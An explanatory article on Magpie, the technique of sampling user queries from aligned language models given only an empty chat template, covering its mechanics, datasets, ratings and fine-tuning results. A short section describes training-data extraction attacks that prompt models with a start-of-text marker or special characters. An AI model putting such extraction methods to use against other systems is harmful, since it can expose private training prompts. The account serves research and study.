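# User queries that aligned language models write when given only an empty chat template

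## Chat templates and the empty user turn

A chatbot built on a large language model normally replies to a message from a person. Researchers who run such a model on their own machines can give it only the text that the software would place before that message. Many models then write the user's message themselves, and it usually reads like an ordinary request. These queries may reflect prompts in the model's training data or a more general representation of what users ask for, though they may contain less information about either than they seem to.

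*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had circulated since June 2024, made the effect widely known. In the paper's example, Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model whose weights Meta has publicly released, receives only a short label marking the start of a user's message. The model then writes, "What materials should I use to build a nest?" When it receives this question back as a user message, it replies that building a nest is "a wonderful project".

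### Next-token prediction, base models and aligned models

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's release note *Welcome Llama 3*. The network takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. An ordinary program then draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in. The draw is partly random, so the same input can lead to a different text each time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, with values below 1 favouring likely tokens and values above 1 giving unlikely ones a better chance.

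At temperature 1, the probability of producing a whole text x₁, …, x_T is the product of the single steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The formula has no term for who is speaking, so the same calculation produces the tokens in both questions and answers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, divides the models' development into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a large multilingual body of text. According to Hugging Face, the original Llama 3 models were pre-trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A base model given a question may answer it or add more questions, because many documents are lists of questions.

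The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant, called an aligned, instruct or chat model. "Aligned" here means that the model has had this training, not that its values are good. For Llama 3 Instruct, Hugging Face lists four methods and more than 10 million human-annotated samples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations with good replies. In rejection sampling, the model produces several replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure picks the best, and training continues on the chosen replies. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model in small steps so that its replies earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other, without a scoring model.

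All four methods are meant to improve the model's replies, not to teach it to ask questions, so the nest example seems odd at first.

### One conversation, piece by piece

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template is a fixed layout that marks where the question ends and the answer begins, using special tokens that are not part of ordinary text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists five of these tokens for Llama 3: one for the start of the text, two that enclose the name of a role ("system", "user" or "assistant"), one for the end of a turn and one for the end of the text.

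The table below shows the full nest conversation. The query and the answer are each several tokens long, but the table does not split them.

| Position | Piece of the sequence | Part | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-text marker | Pre-query template | Program |
| 2 | Marker that opens a header | Pre-query template | Program |
| 3 | The word "user" | Pre-query template | Program |
| 4 | Marker that closes a header | Pre-query template | Program |
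| 5 | Blank line | Pre-query template | Program |
| 6 | "What materials should I use to build a nest?" | Query | Person |
| 7 | End-of-turn marker | Post-query template | Program |
| 8 | Marker that opens a header | Post-query template | Program |
| 9 | The word "assistant" | Post-query template | Program |
| 10 | Marker that closes a header | Post-query template | Program |
| 11 | Blank line | Post-query template | Program |
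| 12 | "Building a nest! That's a wonderful project! …" | Answer | Model |
| 13 | End-of-turn marker | Answer | Model |

Xu and colleagues write the input to an aligned model as x = T_pre ⊕ q ⊕ T_post, where q is the query, T_pre and T_post are the template pieces before and after it, and ⊕ means joining end to end. In the table, x is everything through position 11. The model normally starts generating at position 12.

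Meta counts the blank lines as part of the format, and Hugging Face warns that users must reproduce the format exactly for the model to work well. The template in Xu and colleagues' running text omits the start-of-text marker and the blank line, but the full prompts in their appendix include both, so the appendix is the better guide for repeating the experiment.

A conversation can also open with a system message, which holds standing instructions such as "You are a helpful AI assistant" and comes before the first user header, under its own header. Each model family has its own template. For Llama 2, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a pair of instruction tags around the user's message, with no named roles for user and assistant. Llama 4 returns to role headers but renames the tokens that form them. A pre-query template is therefore specific to one model family, and the Llama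 3 version would be mostly meaningless to a Llama 2 model.

### Why the model continues as the user

In everyday use, the model never writes position 6. Sample code on the model page for Magpie-Align's *Llama 3 8B Magpie Pro SFT 300K v0.1* shows the usual process. The programmer supplies a list containing one message, "Who are you?", with the role "user". A library function wraps that message in the template and adds the assistant header at the end. The model runs only after these steps, so it starts writing where the assistant's reply belongs.

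The model continues the input with an assistant's reply because the input ends with the assistant header. Meta tells developers that the prompt must end with this header for the model to start its answer. The network computes next-token probabilities after every position in the sequence, including those inside the user's message. While a person's text fills those positions, the program discards the predictions.

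If the input ends after position 5, the program has no user message to insert, so it samples one from the model's predictions. The most likely tokens after a user header are those that begin a user's message. Argilla's *Magpie*, the documentation for a tool that automates the procedure, gives the standard explanation that fine-tuning on templated conversations teaches the model that an instruction follows the pre-query tokens, so it carries on "as if it was the user". Xu and colleagues say much the same, but neither source tests the explanation. It also leaves a puzzle, because many developers exclude the user's tokens from the training loss.

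The header makes a user's message likely but doesn't guarantee one. In one of Argilla's sample outputs, the system message casts the model as a mathematics expert who helps secondary-school students. In the user's turn, the model wrote "That's me!", then asked for help with calculus and asked which kinds of calculation the other party was best at. The opening words sound like the expert accepting the job, but the rest sounds like a student. The model seems to have followed both the system message and the user header in choosing whose voice to write in.

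The program ends the message, just as it starts it. The model can only give a high probability to the end-of-turn marker, while the program checks each new token against a list of stopping tokens and stops when it finds a match. Hugging Face's example code for Llama 3 Instruct lists the end-of-turn and end-of-text markers, and limits the output to 256 new tokens in case neither appears. For the later Llama 3.1 models, Meta notes that only base models produce the end-of-text marker, so with an aligned model the end-of-turn marker is the one that stops generation.

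In the Llama 3 template, this same marker ends both user and assistant messages (positions 7 and 13). A model that finishes writing a question therefore produces the token that already tells the program to stop, which leaves one complete query. If the program ignored the marker, the model would most likely write an assistant header and answer its own question, because an assistant message follows the user's in the conversations it trained on.

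### Four inputs that are nearly empty

People describe several different experiments as giving a model "nothing" or "an empty prompt". These experiments end the input at different places, and their results are not interchangeable.

The shortest version is the start-of-text marker alone (position 1 in the table), which marks only the beginning of a text. In Meta's format, both plain-text prompts for the base model and conversations for the instruct model start with this marker. An aligned model that receives it alone could reasonably begin a web article, or write a header and start a conversation, perhaps with a system message. Its output mixes what it learned about documents in general with what it learned about chats.

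The pre-query template (positions 1 to 5) establishes that the text is a chat and that the user speaks next, leaving only the content of the user's message undetermined. The model was given this input when it wrote the nest question.

For an empty user message, the program continues the template past the user header, closing the turn with nothing in it and adding the assistant header. The model then replies to the blank message as the assistant, perhaps with a greeting or an offer of help. This reply is evidence about the assistant's habits and, at best, indirect evidence about users.

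The last version is a neutral phrase fed in as plain text, with no template. There is no user or assistant, and the model continues the phrase as it would any other text. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested the template's effect by running eight instruct models of up to 9 billion parameters with and without their chat templates. Ten of the prompts were open-ended (for instance, "There is no user request. Generate."). A second language model rated how strongly each output referred to the model that wrote it, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). The average was 0.09 with plain text and 0.63 with the template. The corresponding base models scored 0.04.

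The weights and wording were the same in both conditions, so the template alone caused the sevenfold difference. Without a template, the instruct models behaved almost like base models on this measure. The ratings are limited because they come from a single judging model and one author checked only 87 of them by hand, although agreement was high. Maczan also did not measure user queries. Still, the gap is large enough that a bare phrase cannot be treated as a substitute for the pre-query template.

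A system message placed before the user header acts as a prompt, although this method is sometimes also presented as promptless because the user's turn is still blank. Queries generated this way reflect the system message at least as much as they reflect the model. For example, Argilla's other sample system message describes a florist who deals with pests, and the self-generated query that follows asks about flowers and plants for pest control.

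### Why the experiment needs open weights

To stop the input after position 5, a researcher must control the exact sequence of tokens that reaches the network, which is possible with downloaded weights. Meta's model page for the base version of Llama-3-8B includes instructions for running the model on one's own server and sending it a raw string to complete, such as "Once upon a time,". The same kind of server can run an instruct model and send it a pre-query template as the raw string. Anyone who has the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token, and can therefore calculate how likely the model is to write a given user message without generating it.

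With most hosted chat services, the customer sends a list of messages labeled with roles, and the provider's software applies the template out of sight. Hugging Face's release note also shows this kind of interface. The closest a customer can come to an empty turn is a user message with no text. If the service accepts such a message, its software closes the user turn and adds the assistant header, so the model responds to an empty message instead of writing a user query.

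For this reason, the published evidence is about open models. Xu and colleagues report that the method works on several generations of Llama and Qwen, and on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Closed models also learn from conversations in a fixed format, so they would probably write user queries too, but outsiders usually cannot check.

Llama-3-Instruct's weights are open, but its post-training data remain private, as Xu and colleagues point out. A researcher can draw millions of queries from the model but has no list of real training prompts to compare them with.

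## How Magpie gets user queries from an aligned model

Xu and colleagues turned the effect into a two-step procedure. In the first step, a program gives the model only the pre-query template and samples a query, as in the nest example. Because the sampling is random, the program can build a large collection by repeating this step a million times with the same template. It needs no list of topics or example questions.

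In the second step, the program sends the query back to the model as an ordinary user message and collects the answer. Nothing in this input marks the query as the model's own, so the model answers it as it would answer a person's. Magpie produces these pairs of queries and answers as training data for another model.

Xu and colleagues generated the answers with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. For the queries, they varied the temperature between 1 and 1.25, and also varied top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.99, the program draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%.

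These settings make each published dataset, taken as a whole, a distorted sample of what the model predicts users will ask. Only sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded follows the model's own probabilities, and just 300,000 queries in each of the two main datasets were generated that way. In both datasets, 70% of the queries came from temperatures above 1, where unlikely wordings and topics turn up more often than the model's probabilities imply.

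### Four million queries

The two main datasets, Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro, come from the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3 Instruct.

| | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| Queries | 3 million | 1 million |
| Time to write the queries | 1.55 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Time to write the answers | 50 hours | 150 hours |
| Cost per 1,000 question-answer pairs | $0.12 | $1.10 |

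The times are for a server with four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, on which the 8B model wrote more than 500 queries a second. Generating the answers took about 97% of the time for Magpie-Air and 98% for Magpie-Pro. At these prices, the full datasets would cost roughly $360 and $1,100, and the queries alone perhaps $10 to $25.

The paper gives one example query from the 70B model for each of a dozen kinds of task. Some are short, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" and "What does 'sdrawkcaB' mean?" Another opens with "In this game, you will be the host, and I will be the contestant."

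Other queries are a paragraph long. In one, which reads like small talk, the writer describes a cup of coffee that seemed to have two colours and asks whether the recipient has ever noticed this. Another reads like an unfinished textbook exercise. It describes a personnel manager who has data on the salaries of 13 new hires and gives the mean and standard deviation, but doesn't ask for anything. Xu and colleagues picked these examples as representative, so the examples illustrate the range of styles but not how common each one is.

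### Ratings by the model that wrote the queries

Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate the quality and difficulty of every query in both datasets. For quality, the criteria were clarity, specificity and coherence. The model wrote a short assessment, then chose one of five labels from "very poor" to "excellent". For difficulty, it stated what the user wanted and what knowledge the task required, then chose a label from "very easy" to "very hard".

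Most queries were rated "average" or better for quality, and the 70B model's queries were rated higher than the 8B model's, with similar difficulty. In a separate test of the sampling settings, Xu and colleagues converted the labels to a scale from 1 to 5, where a 3 for quality is "average" and a 2 for difficulty is "easy". With no tokens excluded, the 8B model's queries averaged 3.19 for quality at temperature 1 and 2.88 at temperature 1.2. Their difficulty averaged 2.21 and 2.30 at the same temperatures. The typical query is a reasonably clear question that isn't hard to answer, though the paper describes both datasets as high quality.

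The same model wrote and rated the Magpie-Air queries. Because models sometimes favour their own output, Xu and colleagues also had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer, rate them. Its ratings were higher for both quality and difficulty, so self-preference probably did not inflate the original scores, though two models of similar size could share a bias toward tidy questions. The paper reports no human ratings.

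A bigger problem is that the ratings don't measure realism. People often send chatbots vague messages that leave out important details, and the rating prompt instructs the model to mark such messages down. A high score means a query is easy to understand and answer, so a perfectly realistic sample might score worse than Magpie's queries. The paper doesn't include ratings of real users' messages on the same scale, which would have been a useful comparison.

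### Steering the queries with a system message

Xu and colleagues used system messages to get queries on chosen topics. The mathematics message describes the assistant as a guide to solving maths problems and adds that "the user will ask you a wide range of complex mathematical questions," so the model has a description of the user's turn before writing it. Similar messages produce coding and translation requests.

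A system message can also set the language of the query. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues show a system message, written in Chinese, for an assistant that answers users' questions in Chinese. The model then wrote a query in Chinese from a user who wanted to learn about the basic concepts and history of AI. The system message didn't specify a topic, but it described the assistant as an AI, which may be why the query was about AI.

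The wording of a system message can also appear in the query. In a longer example from Argilla's documentation, the florist system message leads the model to write as a flower shop owner who has found worm-like creatures on the roses. The shop owner appeals to "your expertise as a florist AI assistant", which closely follows the system message, even though a real user would not normally see that message.

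Specialised training can also narrow the range of queries a model writes. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model, wrote a request for a Python function that returns the domain of each email address in a list. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, wrote an exercise about a rectangle that doubles in scale.

Even a system message that names no topic can affect the queries a model writes. Llama 3 has no official default message, so Xu and colleagues used one from Vicuna, an earlier chatbot. It describes a chat between "a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant" and says that the assistant gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. With this message, Llama 3 wrote queries that were generally rated easier and lower in quality than those it wrote from the bare template. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving system messages out by default.

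They don't explain the drop. Perhaps a "curious user" suggests simple factual questions, or perhaps the conversations with system messages in Llama 3's training data differed from those without. Whatever the cause, even a bland system message changes the distribution of queries, so results from the bare template shouldn't be pooled with results from a template with a "neutral" system message.

### Fine-tuning scores as indirect evidence

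Xu and colleagues mainly argue that the queries make good training data. They fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model separately on Magpie data and on several other datasets, then compared the resulting assistants on two main tests. In AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, a GPT model chooses between each assistant's answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate is the percentage of these comparisons the assistant wins, adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 challenging user queries and compares the assistant's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

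These scores are from 2024, against opponents from 2023, so they are out of date as a ranking of models. The gaps between datasets are still informative because the base model and the judge stayed the same.

| Training data | Conversations | Source of the answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.21 | 4.0 |
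| WildChat | 652,000 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 14.62 | 8.7 |
| Magpie-Air, first 100,000 | 100,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.17 | 15.7 |
| Magpie-Air, raw | 300,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.99 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.66 | 14.9 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered, new answers | 300,000 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 15.01 | 13.7 |

Self-Instruct is an older method that starts with a small set of tasks written by people, shows a few of them to a model and asks for similar ones. Xu and colleagues ran it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the Magpie-Air queries, so a stronger query writer can't explain the difference in results. The assistant trained on raw Magpie-Air data won 21.99% of its comparisons, against 7.21% for the one trained on Self-Instruct data.

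Dataset size could explain some of the gap, because the Magpie set was three times as large. An appendix repeats the comparison with 100,000 examples each, and Magpie still leads Self-Instruct by 20.17% to 7.21%. Size therefore accounts for less than 2 of the roughly 15 points. According to Xu and colleagues, most of the Self-Instruct queries followed the patterns of the starting tasks, so the set lacked variety. That fits the idea that a model writes a much wider range of requests from an empty template than from a few examples.

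Overlap with the test questions can't explain much of the Magpie-trained assistant's score either. Xu and colleagues searched for Magpie queries that closely resembled test questions and found matches for at most 10 of AlpacaEval's 805. Even if the assistant won all ten because of the overlap, its score would rise by only 1.2 points.

A more serious complication is that each dataset pairs its queries with its own answers, and the base model learns from both. Self-Instruct's procedure may have produced shorter or plainer answers than Magpie's, in which case part of the gap comes from the answers.

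Another appendix shows that the answers can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues kept the filtered Magpie-Air queries but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which they consider about as good as Llama-3-8B-Instruct or slightly weaker. The AlpacaEval score fell by a third, from 22.66% to 15.01%. They call this a slight degradation and conclude that Magpie's success "depends little on the specific response generator used". That conclusion is hard to accept given the AlpacaEval result, but it has better support on Arena-Hard, where the score fell only from 14.9% to 13.7%.

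On AlpacaEval, the model with Qwen2's answers loses to a baseline that added preference optimisation, which scored 18.36%, though they write that it beats every baseline. It leads WildChat, the best baseline that used only supervised fine-tuning, by 0.39 points, well inside the reported uncertainty of about one point.

Some of Magpie's strong AlpacaEval result may come from imitation. The base model was trained on 300,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model. After this training it scores 21.99%, about what a good copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would get, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself scores 22.92%.

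These win rates don't measure how realistic the queries are. WildChat consists of conversations that real people had with GPT models, yet it produced a weaker assistant than Magpie-Air did. The safer inference is that Magpie's queries are coherent and broad enough to teach a base model to follow instructions. They worked less well for reasoning, where the datasets had few examples.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the quality ratings, because filtering with them made little difference to the assistant trained on the 8B model's queries. The filtered version of Magpie-Air kept only queries rated at least "good" in quality and "medium" in difficulty, then favoured those with the longest answers. This filtering raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.67 points, which is also within the uncertainty, and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score.

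### Earlier sampling from almost nothing

Before Magpie, researchers had sampled text from models with almost no prompt mainly to find out what the models had memorised. Xu and colleagues cite several such attacks. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. One of their methods gave the model only the marker for the start of a text. Because GPT-2 had no chat template, it produced text like that found on web pages instead of a user query. Milad Nasr and colleagues later extracted training data from ChatGPT.

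The most similar technique is an attack that Yang Bai and colleagues published in May 2024, a month before Magpie. They prompted models with special characters, such as the punctuation that structures data files and the symbols common in emails and online posts. These characters are cues for the kinds of text they usually appear in, and a user header is a far more precise cue of the same sort.

Xu and colleagues distinguish their work from these attacks by its aim, which was to create public training data rather than recover private data. But the aim doesn't affect what the model produces, so a query sampled for a training set can repeat a private training prompt just as easily as one sampled in an attack.

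Methods for generating synthetic instructions came to need less and less human input. Self-Instruct needed a set of starting tasks. The title of GenQA, released in the same month as Magpie, describes generating millions of instructions "from a handful of prompts". Magpie needs no such prompts, only the empty chat template.

### Which models write queries this way

Xu and colleagues published queries from nine aligned models in four families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The newest are Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The group's Hugging Face page, Magpie-Align, also lists 50,000 conversations that Argilla built with the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The effect therefore occurs across developers and model sizes.

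The paper reports how many queries were collected from each model, but not how often a model wrote something other than a query. Most of the single-turn datasets contain one or three million examples, while the one from Gemma-2-27B has 534,000. Gemma may have failed to write a query more often, but the group may equally have filtered its output or stopped early. Filtering is a reasonable guess because Magpie-Align's list labels the other datasets "raw" but not Gemma's.

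*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) partially replicated this result a year later with OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two models with public post-training data. When given only special tokens from the chat template, the models repeatedly generated text that resembled this data. The experiment covered post-training examples of any kind, so it confirms that template tokens are strong cues but doesn't show how many outputs were well-formed user queries.

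By 2026, researchers were using the first step of Magpie to inspect models. *AuditBench* (2026) tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models. In one of its set-ups, an automated investigator can run a command that samples an opening user message from the model under study. The command places a generic system message before the user header, and the investigator can add further instructions. Given the Vicuna result, the system message probably affects which user messages the investigator sees.

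The procedure also works with images. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) gave a vision-language model a system message and a user turn containing an image but no text. The model wrote an instruction about the image and then answered it. A second model scored the results so that the program could reject weak ones. The image largely determines what the instruction is about, as a topic in a system message would, so this setup is further from an empty turn than anything in the original paper.

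The most detailed figures for newer models come from later in the conversation, at the user turn that follows an assistant's answer. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested how often the Qwen3.5 models wrote a genuine follow-up there. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, did so in only 0.5% to 10.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, even though it answered 96.8% of a set of school-level maths problems correctly.

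Temperature made a large difference. On one dataset, the 27-billion-parameter model went from 1.5% at the lowest temperature to 35.9% at the highest. The model had some of the ability even at low temperatures, but rarely showed it. Magpie's queries were generated at temperatures of 1 and above, so anyone who tests a new model at a low temperature could wrongly conclude that the procedure no longer works.

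Despite these low rates, Qwen3.5 could still succeed at the opening turn, which is a simpler task. An opening query only has to be something a person might want to ask, while a follow-up has to react to a particular answer, and by then the user may have nothing left to ask. The clearest evidence on opening queries still comes from models released in 2024.

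## What an implicit user distribution is

Llama 3 could have written many messages other than the nest question, and it gave each of them some probability. A model's implicit user distribution is the probability it gives to each possible message when its input is only the pre-query template. The distribution is implicit because no developer specifies it.

For a query q with tokens q₁, …, q_n, followed by the end-of-turn marker e, the probability is:

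P(q | T_pre) = p(q₁ | T_pre) · p(q₂ | T_pre, q₁) · … · p(q_n | T_pre, q₁, …, q_{n−1}) · p(e | T_pre, q₁, …, q_n)

The last factor accounts for the end of the message. Without it, the single word "What" would be more probable than any question beginning with "What", since every further token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Including it makes the probabilities of all complete messages add up to 1, as long as the model always ends its message eventually.

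That total covers everything the model might write in the user's place, including a blank message, a stray line of code, or a greeting that sounds like the assistant. The distribution is specific to one set of weights and one exact input, so adding a system message or an earlier exchange changes it.

Individual queries have tiny probabilities. If a query is ten tokens long, end marker included, and each token has a probability of 0.1, the model will write it about once in ten billion attempts. A million samples can therefore show how common a kind of request is, but rarely how probable a particular wording is.

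Calculating the probability of a wording from the model's weights avoids this problem. *Extracting alignment data in open models* did this for the 142,770 training questions of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to a Qwen 2.5 base model. Many of the questions became more likely after the training, and some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A million samples would almost certainly miss a question at the lower probability but would contain about ten copies of it at the higher one.

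### Three distributions that are easy to confuse with it

| Distribution | What it covers | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit user distribution | What the aligned model writes after the pre-query template | Sample from the model, or calculate probabilities from its weights |
| Real users' messages | What people send to a working chatbot | Conversation logs, most of them private |
| Post-training prompts | The user turns in the developer's training examples | Read the dataset, if the developer has published it |
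| Base model's continuations | What the model would have written after the same tokens before post-training | Run the base model, if the developer has published it |

These distributions differ in how often each kind of message appears, so a single query isn't enough to tell them apart. Someone may well have asked a chatbot about building a nest, the same question could be in Meta's training data, and a base model might write it too.

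Real users' messages have no fixed distribution either. A coding tool and a homework helper receive different requests, and those requests change from year to year. Anyone who calls a set of self-generated queries realistic needs to say which users' queries they resemble.

Developers also use different prompts at different stages of post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Messages from real chatbot users make up 11% of its prompts for supervised fine-tuning and about 24% of the pool for preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, uses maths problems and instructions with precise constraints.

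The base model's continuations are a baseline. If a topic is equally common before and after post-training, its presence in the queries is not evidence of what post-training added.

### How decoding changes a sample

A collection of queries reflects the sampling settings as well as the model. Temperature T replaces each token's probability p_i with

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose the first token determines which of three kinds of query the model will write, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to factual questions, 30% to writing requests and 10% to maths problems.

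| Setting | Factual questions | Writing requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Every row uses the same model, but sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would produce about half as many maths problems as the model's own probabilities imply.

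The effect of temperature is less simple for real queries, because it acts on tokens and not on kinds of query. Suppose instead that factual questions begin with six different words at 10% each, while every writing request begins with "Write", at 30%. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the share of factual questions from 60% to 51% and raises the share of writing requests from 30% to 41%. Low temperatures favour requests that open in a standard way, even if another kind of request is more common overall. The same adjustment happens at every later token, so temperature also affects the wording and length of the message.

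Top-p can remove a kind of query altogether. In the example, factual questions and writing requests add up to 90%, so a top-p of 0.9 leaves no maths problems. The lowest value that Xu and colleagues used, 0.99, would keep them. It excludes at most 1% of the probability at each step, but up to 40% of the 50-token queries that a model would write without truncation could contain at least one excluded token. Messages in less common languages or with odd spellings are probably removed most often, because they depend on unlikely tokens.

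Filtering changes the sample again. It kept about 10% of the queries in Magpie-Air and, in most versions, about 30% of those in Magpie-Pro. The filters use the ratings and the distance between each query and its nearest neighbour, calculated from numerical vectors that represent the meaning of the texts. They drop queries at zero distance from another query as repeats.

The raw queries are a better source than the filtered ones for studying the implicit user distribution. Removing repeats makes sense for a training set, but it discards the best evidence of which queries the model is most likely to write, because a query that came up 500 times then counts the same as one that came up once. Most of the filters also favour long answers, so a request for a quick fact can drop out because its answer is short.

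### From plausible requests to knowledge of users

It is tempting to read a list of self-generated queries as the model's picture of its users. Step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An aligned model that receives only the pre-query template writes plausible user requests.
2. The template tokens acquired their meaning in post-training.
3. So the requests reflect what post-training taught the model.
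4. So the model has learned who its users are.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* hypothesizes the middle step of this argument, that a model given the chat template should generate post-training data because only post-training introduces the template. Xu and colleagues come closest to the argument's conclusion. They suggest that models keep an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions", which they leave for others to test, and they write that the mix of tasks in Magpie-Pro fits what people ask for in practice.

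It is well established that models write plausible requests, but a claim about users is about the proportions of different requests, which can't be judged from single messages. For example, if a model wrote "How do I boil an egg?" every time, each request would be plausible but the distribution would be absurd.

The claim about the template tokens holds better for some models than for others. It is harder to support for Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose prefix is mostly ordinary English. The prefix describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it. It also explains how to format the answer, and it ends with "This is the problem:". A base model with no post-training could reasonably continue that text with a problem, so the template's wording may largely explain why Open-Reasoner-Zero does.

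Llama 3's template fits the claim better because it is mostly special tokens. But it still contains the word "user", and a base model may have been trained on many chat transcripts and support logs in which a label like that comes before a question. The model could therefore easily have learned that users ask things before post-training began.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* compared each output from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, with the most similar example in the model's post-training data. The average similarity was 0.857 when the input was only the start-of-text marker and 0.892 when the user tag followed it. Adding the tag therefore made the outputs only modestly more similar to post-training data. Without the same figures for the base model, it is hard to say how much of the 0.857 comes from post-training.

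OLMo 2 also shows why the requests might not reflect post-training in particular. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the model's technical report, describes a mid-training stage, in which the base model is trained on a smaller selection of higher-quality text after the main pre-training run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, about a sixth of this text came from FLAN, a large collection of older language-processing tasks written as instructions. Another fifth was mathematical text, including the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

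Both sources appear again in post-training, where the fine-tuning mix includes about 90,000 prompts from a version of FLAN and the reinforcement learning stage uses GSM8K. If the finished model writes a word problem in the user's place, it could have learned that kind of problem before it ever saw a chat template. Post-training may have taught it only that a question belongs there, which seems more likely when developers compute the loss only on the answers during fine-tuning.

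Comparing the aligned model with its base model on the same template would help separate the two. Even then, post-training might have strengthened an existing tendency without adding any of the content.

### Who writes the "user" prompts

Even if the queries matched the post-training prompts perfectly, the last step would hold only if those prompts came from the model's users or from people much like them.

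A model post-trained only on exam questions would write exam questions in the user's turn. These would reflect its training accurately but be a poor guide to what almost anyone who later used it would ask. Something close to this happened at the end of OLMo 2's training. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse on maths than an earlier version, so its developers trained it further, first on GSM8K alone and then on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last "user" messages in its training were therefore all competition maths problems, chosen to improve its maths score.

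The supervised fine-tuning data are broader, and *Tulu 3* lists their sources. OLMo 2 follows this recipe, and the mix for its 7-billion-parameter model has 939,104 prompts. This equals Tulu's total without its 240 hard-coded prompts, which the table also omits.

| Part of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning mix | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding and instruction-following prompts written by GPT-4o from personas | 284,919 | 30.3% |
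| Other maths problems | 114,312 | 12.2% |
| Safety and refusal prompts | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Other coding problems | 107,276 | 11.4% |
| Older language-processing tasks, scientific texts and data tables | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Real users' messages to GPT-4, from WildChat | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Multilingual prompts | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| General chat prompts by volunteers and expert annotators | 16,632 | 1.8% |

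The largest group is especially misleading as evidence about people. Tulu's developers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short description of a person, such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and asked it to create a matching problem. They used about 250,000 of these personas for variety. A model that learned to imitate the resulting prompts would have learned what problems GPT-4o writes for such personas. It would still seem to reflect a wide range of users, because the prompts can read as though many different people wrote them.

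The developers also chose data for practical and legal reasons. They left out ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, because the people who posted them had not agreed to their use in training. They added maths and coding sets to improve particular skills. For some OLMo 2 models, they removed synthetic prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, because these came with answers in which the model made up its own cutoff date. These decisions were sensible, but none of them made the prompts more representative of users.

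Less is public about Llama 3's prompts. According to Meta's model card, the fine-tuning data include human-annotated examples and public instruction datasets but no data from Meta's users. The public datasets may still contain messages that people sent to other chatbots.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives more detail, mainly about the 405-billion-parameter model, which came out after the models behind Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro. Annotators supplied many of the prompts. As the model improved from round to round, Meta had them write more complex prompts in areas where the model was still weak.

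Llama 3 itself wrote many of the others. To make about a million coding conversations, Meta showed the model random code snippets and asked it for programming problems inspired by them. For training in tool use, the model wrote user prompts that required a tool, such as questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. Another 8% of the fine-tuning examples were "exam-like". According to the paper, "most of our training data is model-generated", although that includes answers as well as prompts.

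Given this history, any likeness between Magpie's queries and real requests could also come from the annotators' knowledge of users. Meta writes that its multilingual annotators mostly wrote open-ended prompts representing real-world uses. If annotators are good at imagining what people ask, a model trained on their prompts could write realistic queries without having learned from actual users.

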